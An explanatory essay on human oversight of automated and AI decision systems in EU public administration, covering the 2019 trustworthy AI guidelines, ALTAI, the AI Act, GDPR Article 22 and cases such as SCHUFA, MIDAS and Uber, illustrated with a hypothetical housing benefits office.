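# Human oversight of AI in public administration under the EU's trustworthy AI requirements

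## What human oversight of AI in government means

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system, judge its outputs and can intervene. The ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019, list "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, legally requires that people can effectively oversee the systems it classes as high-risk. Public authorities use many such systems, for instance to assess benefit claims or asylum applications.

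A benefits office might use a computer system to score each application for housing support from 0 to 100 for how likely the applicant is to qualify. Each application includes payslips, a lease and a list of the people living at the address, and an official signs the decision. Her signature proves very little about oversight, because she may have spent an hour on the file or four seconds, and the office may have arranged the work so that her view could not change the decision.

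### Three uses of a score

The office could approve payment in every case that scores above 80 and refuse it in every case that scores below 20, without an official opening the file. These decisions are automated, even if an official's name is on the letter, because no person assesses the case before they take effect.

In decision support, the system gives a score, flag or recommendation to an official who formally decides. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, treats such systems as partially automated in its 2025 paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. Before the official sees a score, the system has already determined which data count and what to infer from them. The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, which in 2017 began using a tool that sorted suspects into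 low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Where officials rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises the organisation to treat the system as if it were fully automated.

The office might also use scores to choose which current recipients an inspector visits. Selection burdens these people before anyone has decided anything about their benefit, because they have to find old papers and let a stranger into their home, whatever the inspector concludes. The EDPS likewise says that when systems pick people for arrest and search, the harm comes before the human assessment that releases them. Selection also affects what the office learns, since inspectors find irregularities only among the people they visit.

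A process that starts by selecting people can end by making automated decisions about them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used against fraud. With no human involvement at any step, MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked, charged those who did not answer and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

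### Written rules and learned models

A system of this kind need not involve AI. Programmers can write a statute's conditions directly into code, and the EDPS still counts the result as automated decision-making. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, caused harm through a simple comparison of tax-office income data with the income that welfare recipients had reported. Discrepancies often led to debt notices without adequate human review.

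Suppose the housing statute counts income in the month of application, but the programmer has the system divide last year's income by twelve. The system gets the figure wrong for everyone whose earnings changed during the year, and will keep doing so for new applicants. The error is large but easy to locate. One persistent applicant can expose it, and a lawyer can compare the code with the statute. The office can then correct a single line and will know which cases to reopen.

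Developers build a learned model from past cases rather than by writing conditions. They give an algorithm several years of closed cases, each with the outcome officials reached, and the algorithm adjusts numerical weights until its scores match those outcomes as closely as possible. The model therefore reflects the statute only as officials applied it in those cases, including their habits and mistakes. Crootof and colleagues trace bias in such systems to their designers, to data that cover some groups poorly, and to data that accurately record an unequal reality.

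A hypothetical example shows why the resulting errors are hard to see. The model scores 10,000 applications and gets 500 wrong. It misjudges 400 of the 1,000 self-employed applicants and 100 of the other 9,000, so the error rate is 40% for the self-employed and about 1% for everyone else. An official who handles 20 files a day will see, on average, two self-employed applicants and slightly less than one wrong score among them. Each wrong score has a plausible explanation, such as odd invoices or a first year with little trading. The pattern appears only when someone counts results by group, which the official does not do when handling individual files.

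Learned models are not always harder to read than written rules. A small decision tree, which sorts cases by a sequence of yes-or-no tests, can be learned from data and still fit on a page, while a benefits code with thousands of interacting conditions may be too complex for most readers to follow. Still, when written rules contain an error, someone can find the line responsible and compare it with the law, whereas most learned models have no such line.

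### Agency and oversight

Human agency is people's ability to make their own informed decisions when an AI system is involved. It applies to both the official and the applicant. According to the European Commission's summary of the 2019 guidelines, AI systems should empower people and allow them to make informed decisions, and there must also be proper oversight mechanisms.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence its operations or effects. It adds that a mere observer is not enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) builds on this work and asks that people actively monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and intervene if necessary.

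An office can have human oversight without giving applicants agency, or the reverse. Suppose an official checks every housing application against the documents and corrects any wrong scores, but the office never tells applicants that a system scored them. The office has oversight, but a refused applicant cannot challenge a score she does not know about. Now suppose an office explains the score in every letter and offers a fresh assessment by hand to anyone who asks. Applicants there have considerable agency, but if nobody monitors the system itself, its errors will continue to affect those who do not ask.

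An official may also lack agency even when she can override the system's score, for example if her manager wants an explanation each time she does. The EDPS uses "agency" mainly to mean this practical freedom to depart from the system's output.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The guidelines name three approaches to oversight, and the benefits office could adopt any of them or combine them.

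- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. A cycle here is one application, so an official sees each application with its score and can change the result before the letter goes out.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** people take part in the design and monitor the running system, without handling each decision. Staff help to set the score above which payment is automatic, follow the number of refusals in each district, and halt the system if refusals in one district suddenly double.
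- **Human-in-command:** people control the system's overall use, including whether to use it at all. The head of the office allows scoring for housing support, forbids it for disability benefits, and can withdraw it altogether.

Usage varies outside the guidelines. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human "over the loop" who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. This is close to human-in-command, but the definition omits the choice not to use the system.

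A more consequential disagreement is about where human-in-the-loop ends and human-on-the-loop begins. Suppose software sends every refusal letter after 48 hours unless an official stops it. She can intervene in each case, so she is in the loop by the definition above. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, would place her on the loop, because their test is what happens when she does nothing. She is a "gate" if no letter can leave without her approval, and a "switch" if letters leave unless she objects. If half the staff are ill for a week, applications pile up behind a gate, while with a switch the refusals all go out unread. An auditor can apply this test by checking what the software does at the deadline, without guessing what anyone was thinking.

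Baum and Laux also distinguish interventions by when they take effect. An official who monitors decisions as they are being made can still correct a mistake before it affects the applicant. An official who reviews last week's log can only improve future decisions, because the letters have already gone out. Limits that staff set beforehand, such as a ban on automatic refusals for families with children, affect all cases at once rather than individual ones.

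They go further, concluding that a required signature makes the official part of the process but does not by itself make her its overseer. This departs from EU usage, which counts human-in-the-loop as a form of oversight. Their warning holds under either definition, because an official whose approval is required can still approve everything without scrutiny.

### Meaningful and effective oversight

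Automation bias is the ordinary psychological tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it does not require laziness or bad faith. When an official sees a system's score before she has formed a view, she notices facts in the file that fit the score and does not look for facts that contradict it. If the system has been right for weeks, checking feels like wasted effort. If it works on data she does not fully understand, she may think herself unqualified to object. She also has to justify disagreement in writing, while she can agree with one click. When automation bias takes hold, a system that officially only supports decisions comes very close to making them, an arrangement that some scholars call "quasi-automation".

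The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls oversight "meaningful" when it is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions and goes beyond a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. Oversight is "effective" when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" by preventing or limiting harm, making treatment fairer, and making decisions sounder, more reliable and more accountable. The EDPS uses these as working definitions for its own September 2025 paper and says they are not legal interpretations.

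As worded, the two definitions overlap because both depend on better decisions. They are more useful if they describe different things. Oversight is meaningful if a person really assesses the case and can change the outcome, and effective if it measurably prevents or reduces harm. An official who reads every file carefully and has full authority to overrule the score, but still misses most of the wrong scores, provides meaningful but largely ineffective oversight. Conversely, a colleague who sees refusals double in one district and stops the system may spare hundreds of people a wrongful refusal without assessing any applications.

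Neither "meaningful" nor "effective" oversight has a settled measure. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found that policies agree in rejecting rubber-stamping but give no standard for judging whether oversight is meaningful. With effectiveness, an authority can at least count the harm avoided. But Baum and Laux, who define an overseer as someone with the preparation and position to reduce AI-related risks substantially, concede that there is no ground truth for what is "safe enough".

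### What the oversight is for

The amount of oversight an office needs depends on what the oversight is for. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for putting a person in the loop, including slowing decisions down and preserving jobs, and observe that lawmakers rarely state which one they intend. An authority that decides about people mainly wants oversight to catch errors, fit decisions to unusual circumstances, respect the person concerned, and ensure that someone is answerable.

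The obvious purpose of human oversight is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit of Michigan's MIDAS system found that 93% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those involving a human reviewer. The gap suggests that reviewers helped, although the cases they saw may have differed from the others to begin with. The error rate was still high even with human review.

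A system can apply its criteria correctly and still reach a bad result. For example, an applicant's payslips may put her just above the income limit even though her employer went bankrupt and never paid the last two. The EDPS wants welfare systems to pass such cases to a person, including cases of undocumented hardship and income records that conflict with the declared income. However, officials who tailor every decision give up some of the consistency that made the system attractive, so two families with the same income may get different answers.

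Respect for the person is harder to define. The strong form of the argument is that a consequential decision by machine reduces people to data records, so they are owed a human decision-maker even if that human is no more accurate. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's work on "role-reversible judgment" adds the democratic argument that whoever dispenses justice should also be liable to face the laws they apply, which a machine cannot be. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called the strong dignitary view "neo-Luddite". Crootof and colleagues find a weaker form more palatable, in which the human matters because of what they do, such as listening to the applicant's account or giving reasons that the applicant can contest. This form is also easier to test, because an office can show whether someone listened to the applicant.

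Human oversight also involves answerability. Rahwan (2017) notes in *Society-in-the-Loop* that a person who would bear the consequences of a system's mistakes has an incentive to minimise them. That incentive helps only if she can act on it. Crootof and colleagues would hold the human responsible where she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, she becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a failure and so protecting the system and the people who bought and designed it.

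These purposes require different overseers. Detecting that the invented model fails the self-employed takes an analyst who compares results across thousands of cases. The woman with the unpaid wages needs an official with discretion and time for a conversation, and if the aim is respect, that conversation has to take place even when it will not change the result. The person who answers for the system should be senior enough to withdraw it. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) separates the "practical decision-maker", such as a caseworker, from the "strategic decision-maker", who settles values and long-term aims, and argues that the caseworker can face an unresolvable conflict between the individual case and the strategic goal. If the head of the office wants fewer refusals overturned on appeal and the official wants to help the applicant before her, reviewing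 the file more carefully will not reconcile those aims.

Selection for investigation needs another arrangement, in which someone examines the selection criteria and the list of people selected before inspections begin. An official who reviews the inspector's findings may well protect an innocent recipient from losing benefits, but the recipient will already have been inspected.

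## How the EU's trustworthy AI requirements frame human agency and oversight

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. The group worked independently, so its texts do not state the Commission's official position. It released a first draft of its ethics guidelines in December 2018. According to the Commission, the draft received more than 500 comments. The group presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

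The guidelines begin with general aims and end with practical questions. Trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and robustness concerns the social setting as well as the technology. The group addressed only the ethical and robust parts and assumed compliance with the law. A benefits office therefore cannot learn from the guidelines whether the law allows it to automate refusals.

The ethical part starts from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given result. These principles can conflict. The group's example is predictive policing, which may prevent crime but can involve surveillance that limits people's freedom. The group did not rank the principles for such cases, and asked organisations to reason through the conflict and document their choice.

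The group drew up its seven requirements to put the principles into practice. The list begins with human agency and oversight, but the group considered all seven equally important. The other six concern technical robustness, privacy and data management, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability.

### Rights, agency and oversight in the first requirement

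The first requirement, human agency and oversight, has three parts, and the part on fundamental rights applies earliest. If a system could infringe people's rights, the organisation should assess the risks before development begins, including whether it can reduce them or justify them as necessary in a democratic society. It should also give outsiders a way to report possible infringements later.

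The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a checklist that followed the guidelines, includes sample questions for such an assessment. The questions cover discrimination, the rights of the child, data protection, and freedom of expression and assembly. A housing support office would have to add its own questions about housing assistance and access to an effective remedy, both of which the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights covers.

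On human agency, the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI state that people should have the knowledge and tools to understand an AI system and, where possible, to challenge it. The system should help them make better choices in line with their own goals and should not manipulate them. The guidelines also treat as central the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right is already part of EU data protection law.

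This part of the guidelines refers to "users", a word that fits an official using an AI system better than an applicant awaiting a decision. ALTAI is clearer because it separates "end-users" from "subjects", the people whom a decision affects. Some of its questions cover both groups. For instance, an organisation must consider whether either group could be confused about whether a decision came from an algorithm. The question about over-reliance concerns only end-users.

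Oversight, the third part of the requirement, should prevent a system from undermining human autonomy or causing other harm. The guidelines suggest human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. They also require that public enforcers be able to exercise oversight in line with their mandate, so an authority cannot treat oversight as purely internal, and an auditor or regulator needs access too.

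### Less oversight, more testing

Two passages in the final text are directly relevant to large caseloads. In the first, the group concedes that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Suppose an agency compares 300,000 current benefit payments with new income data every night. If officials spent two minutes on each comparison, they would need 10,000 hours a night. Even an agency with enough staff might not want this, because officials would be reading the private records of people whose payments nobody has questioned.

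The second passage requires more extensive testing and stricter governance when humans can exercise less oversight over a system, other things being equal. The agency may leave routine comparisons to the system, but it should then test the system more thoroughly on cases with known answers and set stricter rules on who may change the threshold for stopping a payment. The guidelines do not specify how much extra testing makes up for checking only one case in fifty.

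The rule refers to the oversight a person *can exercise*. An authority would therefore be justified in applying it in reverse, and testing less because an official signs every letter, only if the signature reflected real scrutiny. An official with four seconds per file can exercise almost no oversight, so her office also needs the extensive testing.

### What oversight needs from the other requirements

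An official who disagrees with a system's score needs to know something about how the system reached it and where it tends to fail. The guidelines cover this information under transparency, which includes telling people about a system's capabilities and limitations. The applicant's agency also depends on transparency.

The official also relies on the work done under the technical robustness requirement. The supplier of the hypothetical housing model could truthfully call it 95% accurate even though it misjudges 40% of self-employed applicants. An official who knows only the overall figure will trust the model with those applicants too. The High-Level Expert Group on AI warns in ALTAI that accuracy may not be the most suitable measure and suggests monitoring false positives and false negatives, which here would separate wrongful approvals from wrongful refusals. These figures would reveal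 the problem with self-employed applicants only if someone also broke them down by group.

Robustness also includes a fall-back plan. If the office has no other way to process applications, stopping the system means nobody receives housing support, so a manager will hesitate to stop it even when she suspects a serious fault.

Accountability covers what happens after an official has missed an error. The applicant needs accessible redress, and an auditor needs records of what the system recommended and what the official did. Without those records, the auditor cannot tell whether officials corrected 200 bad scores or none.

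### Answering the assessment list for a benefits system

The 2019 guidelines included an assessment list. More than 350 stakeholders helped pilot it, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). During the pilot, the group also held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies. It published the revised list, ALTAI, on 17 July 2020 and recommends that a mixed team complete it, which might include designers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers.

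The table applies its oversight questions and two of its agency questions to the housing support office. The office and all the answers are hypothetical.

| Question in ALTAI, shortened | Empty answer | Answer that someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Which form of human oversight applies? | Human-in-the-loop, because an official signs every decision. | An official must approve each refusal before the letter leaves. Approvals above a score of 80 go out automatically, and staff examine a random sample every week. The head of the office decides each year whether to keep the system. |
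| Have the overseers had specific training in oversight? | All staff completed an online course about AI. | Officials practised on closed housing files that included known wrong scores, and the office recorded which ones they found. |
| Are there ways to detect and respond to adverse effects? | Applicants can send a complaint by e-mail. | An analyst compares refusals and successful appeals by group each month. A named manager must act within five working days if one group's refusals double. |
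| Is there a stop button or a procedure to abort safely? | The IT department can switch off the server. | The duty manager can suspend scoring without asking the supplier. Officials then process applications by hand, and they rehearsed this before launch. |
| Do controls reflect any self-learning or autonomous nature? | Not applicable. | The model does not change during use. The supplier may install a retrained version only after the office has repeated its tests. |
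| Are there procedures against over-reliance? | The manual tells officials to remain critical. | Officials note a provisional view before they see the score, and managers regularly examine files in which the two differed. |
| Do people know that an algorithm was involved? | The website's privacy statement has a sentence about AI. | Each refusal letter explains that a model scored the application, which data it used and how to request a fresh assessment. |

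A list of this kind is easy to complete badly because every answer in the middle column could be true. The first answer shows only that a human is present. The EDPS warns that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes, and that organisations should not use one to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. The answers in the right column are more useful because an auditor could find them to be false, for example by requesting the list of training files or phoning the duty manager to ask how to suspend scoring.

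Even good answers to ALTAI's oversight questions leave gaps, because none of the questions covers how many files an official handles, how long she has for each, or whether she has ever caught a wrong score. An office could train its officials well, install a stop button and compare refusals by group, and still give them four seconds per file.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI calls its assessment list, ALTAI, an initial approach to evaluation. It invites organisations to add or leave out elements, and says that using the list does not guarantee that a system meets the seven requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 position paper, places simple checklists at one end of a range of possible compliance tests and resource-intensive methods at the other. It also cites research suggesting that oversight requirements are particularly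 hard to put into operation and test. For a benefits office, ALTAI works best as an agenda for a meeting before it buys a system, when the answers can still change the contract.

### The 2020 White Paper

In summer 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the newly elected Commission President, promised AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), in February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document in which it sets out ideas before proposing a law.

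In the White Paper the European Commission suggested binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI. In general a use would count as high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use involved significant risks. Social security, employment services, asylum, migration, border control and the judiciary were among the parts of the public sector that the law could cover. The Commission took the expert group's guidelines into account in drawing up the requirements, which included human oversight, and described four forms that oversight could take:

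- **Approval beforehand:** an output has no effect until a human has reviewed and validated it. The example is that only a human may reject an application for social security benefits.
- **Review afterwards:** an output takes effect immediately, but a human can review it later, as when a system rejects a credit card application.
- **Monitoring in operation:** a human watches the system and can intervene or deactivate it, for instance with a stop button in a driverless car.
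- **Limits set in the design phase:** a driverless car stops operating when visibility is too low for its sensors.

The Commission said that the right form of oversight depends on the intended use and the effects on people, but did not explain why a benefit refusal needs human review beforehand and a credit card refusal only afterwards. A likely reason is that someone wrongly refused social security may not be able to pay the rent while waiting for a review, whereas people can usually manage without a credit card for a month until the bank reviews the case.

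The benefit example is stricter than the form of oversight it illustrates. An official can "validate" fifty refusals prepared by a system by approving them as a batch, but if only a human may refuse a benefit, the official seems to have to reach each decision herself. The example covers only rejections, so an office that followed it could still approve clear cases automatically. Applicants would get faster decisions, although someone wrongly approved might later have to repay the money.

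The Commission's White Paper also narrowed the expert group's heading "human agency and oversight" to "human oversight" in its list of proposed legal requirements. It kept human autonomy as a reason for oversight, but the requirement no longer covered a person's ability to understand and challenge a system.

### What reached the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The guidelines appear in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, which help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. Recital 7 states that the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recital 27 lists the group's seven requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles", because the Act sets its own binding requirements. The recital recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct and encourages standard-setting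 bodies to consider them.

Recital 73 explains the oversight duty. Developers should design high-risk systems so that people can oversee how they function, and the provider should identify suitable oversight measures before the system goes on the market or into service. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override, a requirement that derives from the White Paper's fourth form of oversight. The people assigned to oversight need competence, training and authority, as well as information that helps them decide whether, when and how to intervene.

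*Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal portal In Principle, derives this duty from the guidelines' principle of respect for human autonomy. The wording also shows the connection, since the Act's article on oversight repeats ALTAI's "stop button" and the option of not using the system in a particular situation, which the group had included in human-in-command.

The Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk benefits system, but it does not reserve refusals for humans, as the White Paper's social security example did. It comes closest to such a rule for certain biometric identification systems, where recital 73 describes separate confirmation by at least two people before anyone acts on a match. The guidelines described a trade-off between oversight and testing, but the Act requires both for high-risk systems and lets the extent of oversight vary with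 the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

The largest loss is in human agency. Even if the housing office fully meets the oversight duty and a trained official with real authority checks every refusal, a self-employed applicant may not understand which months of income counted or how different invoices would have changed her score. Under the guidelines, the office should, where possible, give her the knowledge to assess and challenge the system. The oversight duty gives powers to the official and protects the applicant only through the official. Other parts of the Act fill some of this gap. They ban certain manipulative systems, require that people be informed about some high-risk uses and grant a right to an explanation of some decisions, but none creates a general duty to support people's own informed choices.

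### The objection that voluntary principles bind nobody

Before the Act, an office could ignore the guidelines without risking a fine, and a refused applicant could not win a case on the guidelines alone. An office could also complete ALTAI, publish the favourable answers and change nothing, because no outside body had to check the answers. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019), stakeholders had broadly welcomed the guidelines as practical and concrete. However, the guidelines were voluntary, which gave developers and suppliers a reason to welcome them.

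For oversight, it is largely right to defend the guidelines as a template for law. The White Paper took up the requirement within a year, and the Act made it binding for high-risk systems. The defence is weaker for agency, most of which stayed in the voluntary text, and later law does not help people whom an authority harmed in the meantime. Human Rights Watch, in a question-and-answer document about the proposed Act, also asked whether its oversight requirements would protect people from failures of welfare automation.

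The guidelines remain useful to an authority that wants to do more than the law requires. A city council, for example, can make ALTAI's voluntary questions binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract and making payment depend on satisfactory answers.

### The push for adoption

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*, published on 8 October 2025, encourages companies and public sector organisations to adopt an "AI first policy", which means changing how they solve problems by integrating AI and building on European solutions. The Commission is mobilising around €1 billion for the strategy's actions across all sectors. It expects AI to make public services more efficient and accessible while upholding non-discrimination.

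The strategy does not weaken the oversight duty, and its introduction places the whole effort "in line with the AI Act". However, the key passage contains only a brief caution, that organisations should take up AI "while evaluating its potential benefits and risks", and does not mention human oversight. The sentence with this caution refers to European companies, although the one before it includes public bodies.

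The two aims are compatible in principle, since an authority can consider AI first and then decide against it, but checking a system's output takes up some of the staff time the system saves. If a score saves an official ten minutes on a housing file and a proper check of that score takes eight, the office gains two minutes per file. A manager who has promised savings closer to ten minutes will find them most easily by cutting back on checks. An "AI first" policy also changes who has to justify their decision, because the head of an office who decides against using a system may now have to explain why she departed from the policy.

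The European Commission has since begun to follow up on the strategy. *Commission steps up efforts to accelerate AI adoption in the public sector* announces practical tools, guidance and incentives for an "AI-first approach", to help authorities integrate AI "efficiently, safely and at scale". Another Commission report, *Advancing AI adoption in EU public administrations*, examines how to take adoption further.

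The European Commission wants to remove obstacles to AI adoption, including low AI literacy and uncertainty about how to deploy AI responsibly. These hamper oversight at least as much as adoption, because an official who does not understand a scoring system can still use it but cannot tell when it is wrong.

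## Deciding whether a decision may be automated at all

A benefits office that wants to act on a system's scores must first find out whether the law lets it do so without an official assessing each case. The AI Act does not settle this, since it mainly regulates how organisations build and use high-risk systems. The answer comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and from national administrative law. The office can take four questions in order:

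1. **Does the decision have a legal effect on someone, or affect her to a similar degree?** If it does neither, the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions does not apply, although its general rules on personal data still do.
2. **Does the system decide alone?** The restriction does not cover a decision if an official really assesses the case and can change the outcome.
3. **Does a law authorise the automation and protect the people concerned?** Without one, an authority will usually need an official to decide.
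4. **Does the decision call for discretion?** Discretion is the freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes, such as whether to waive a repayment. Some national laws reserve these choices for people.

The office should determine separately whether it may automate approvals, refusals, suspensions and repayment demands. The same software may produce all of them, but the law can allow automation for one and forbid it for another.

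### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. An office therefore cannot automate its refusals and act only when someone complains.

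A refusal of housing support has a legal effect, and the EU data protection regulators' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions give the denial of housing benefit as an example. An approval also has a legal effect, and Article 22 makes no exception for favourable decisions. If the housing office automatically pays applicants who score above 80 and refuses those who score below 20, it needs a legal ground for both. An automatic reminder about a missing payslip probably doesn't affect anyone significantly, unless the software also stops payment if the applicant doesn't reply.

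The prohibition does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A benefits office will usually have to rely on authorisation by law. It can rarely use the contract exception, because its applicants claim under a statute. It can rarely rely on consent either, because consent must be freely given and someone who needs the money for rent is in no position to refuse.

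The CJEU held that a law permitting automation must also oblige the authority to use appropriate statistical methods, keep errors to a minimum, correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects. The person affected must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. The processing must also satisfy the GDPR's general principles, such as using no more data than necessary, which a national parliament cannot set aside.

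SyRI, a Dutch system that profiled people to detect social fraud, had a basis in statute. The District Court of The Hague still struck it down in 2020 for insufficient transparency and inadequate safeguards (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025, *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*).

Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data and ethnic origin. An automated decision may be based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. In both cases, the authority needs suitable safeguards. Recital 71 of the GDPR adds that such decisions should not concern a child. A recital does not create a ban by itself, but a youth welfare office would need a very good reason to disregard this one.

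Police forces and prosecutors follow a parallel rule in Article 11 of the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive when they process data for criminal matters. It prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and guarantees at least human intervention. Consent and contract are not exceptions. For EU institutions, Article 24 of Regulation 2018/1725 closely follows Article 22 of the GDPR.

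### When a score becomes the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the judgment as OQ. SCHUFA, a private German company, had sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions about contracts, an argument that a supplier of risk scores to a public authority could make too.

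The Administrative Court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating such a score could already be an automated decision. The CJEU broke Article 22 into three conditions and took them in turn:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the term. The Court read it broadly, relying on recital 71, under which a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that the calculation of a probability can qualify.
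- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software profiled people and produced the scores automatically.
- **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient, so the score at the very least affected applicants significantly.

The CJEU concluded that where a score plays a determining role in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The court was concerned that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA, which produced the score, would not have to give the applicant the additional information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions, and the bank might have to provide that information but would generally not have it.

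The ruling depends heavily on facts that the CJEU did not establish itself. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the scores. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to determine whether the score had played a determining role in this case and whether an exception applied. The CJEU did not specify what percentage of the time lenders must follow a score before the score itself counts as a decision.

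The closest public-sector equivalent is when one body calculates a score and another acts on it. Suppose a tax agency sends the housing office a fraud score for each recipient, and the office stops payments to nearly everyone with a high score. On the CJEU's reasoning, the tax agency makes an automated decision when it produces the score, and needs a law that authorises that decision.

If the housing office both calculates the score and decides, the argument about a gap in protection is weaker because one body holds all the information, but the reasoning about a determining role still applies. An office that refuses 970 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores should expect a court to look closely at what its officials do.

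The figure would not prove that the system decides, because the officials may have examined every file and correctly found that the 970 applicants did not qualify. The office would then need evidence of this, such as notes officials made before they saw the score or an explanation of how the other 30 cases differed. If it has only signatures, it should assume that Article 22 applies. The European Data Protection Supervisor's advice on heavy reliance leads to the same conclusion.

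### What makes human involvement more than token

Under the basic test in the regulators' 2018 guidelines, which the Dutch law professor Gerrit-Jan Zwenne (2022) quotes, a decision based on what is in effect a system's recommendation about someone is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision. Elsewhere the guidelines require that this person have the authority and competence to change the outcome and consider all relevant data. An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the system's results.

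The reference to other factors is the hardest part to satisfy. An official who sees only a name and a score of 17 has nothing else to consider, however senior she is. In the housing office, she would need at least the payslips, the lease and the applicant's own explanation, and enough time to read them.

Formal authority may not be enough either. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority began a consultation on what meaningful human intervention requires. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), its draft said that assessors must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must do so when warranted.

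Court proceedings about Uber show how hard it can be to prove real human involvement. Uber used software to detect possible fraud by its drivers. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the case at first instance, describes a process in which Uber deactivated an account after two employees of its risk team had both agreed to it. This looks stricter than the procedure in most benefits offices, where a single official signs.

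In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not persuaded by Uber's claim that risk staff in Kraków investigated each case by hand after a fraud signal. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber did not show that their work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber deactivated the drivers' accounts without hearing them first. The court also had no examples or figures of cases in which the team spoke to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

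Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* likewise records that the court rejected the company's "human in the loop" argument. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, but found insufficient grounds for this in the fourth driver's case.

An authority should be able to show that human review was more than symbolic. One reviewer who writes down what she checked and why she agreed may count for more than two who leave no record of their reasoning. The authority should also be able to produce cases in which a reviewer changed the result. If thousands of people received refusals in a year and reviewers changed none of the results, the authority will find this difficult to explain, although it does not prove that the review was symbolic.

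In a much larger case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that co-operated in the case, explains that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. These were automated individual decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention", and they significantly affected drivers, who could no longer accept rides or earn money through the platform.

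Uber disputes parts of this account. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that it would appeal. The case covers events from 2018 to 2022. A court may still reduce or annul the fine, so the case carries less weight as a precedent than SCHUFA.

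Even so, public authorities should note the finding on temporary measures. Suppose the housing office's software suspends payment as soon as it detects a mismatch in a tenant's income, and an inspector reviews the file three weeks later. Even if the review is thorough, the tenant has already missed her rent. The suspension is a separate decision, and it is still automated even if a person reviews the case later.

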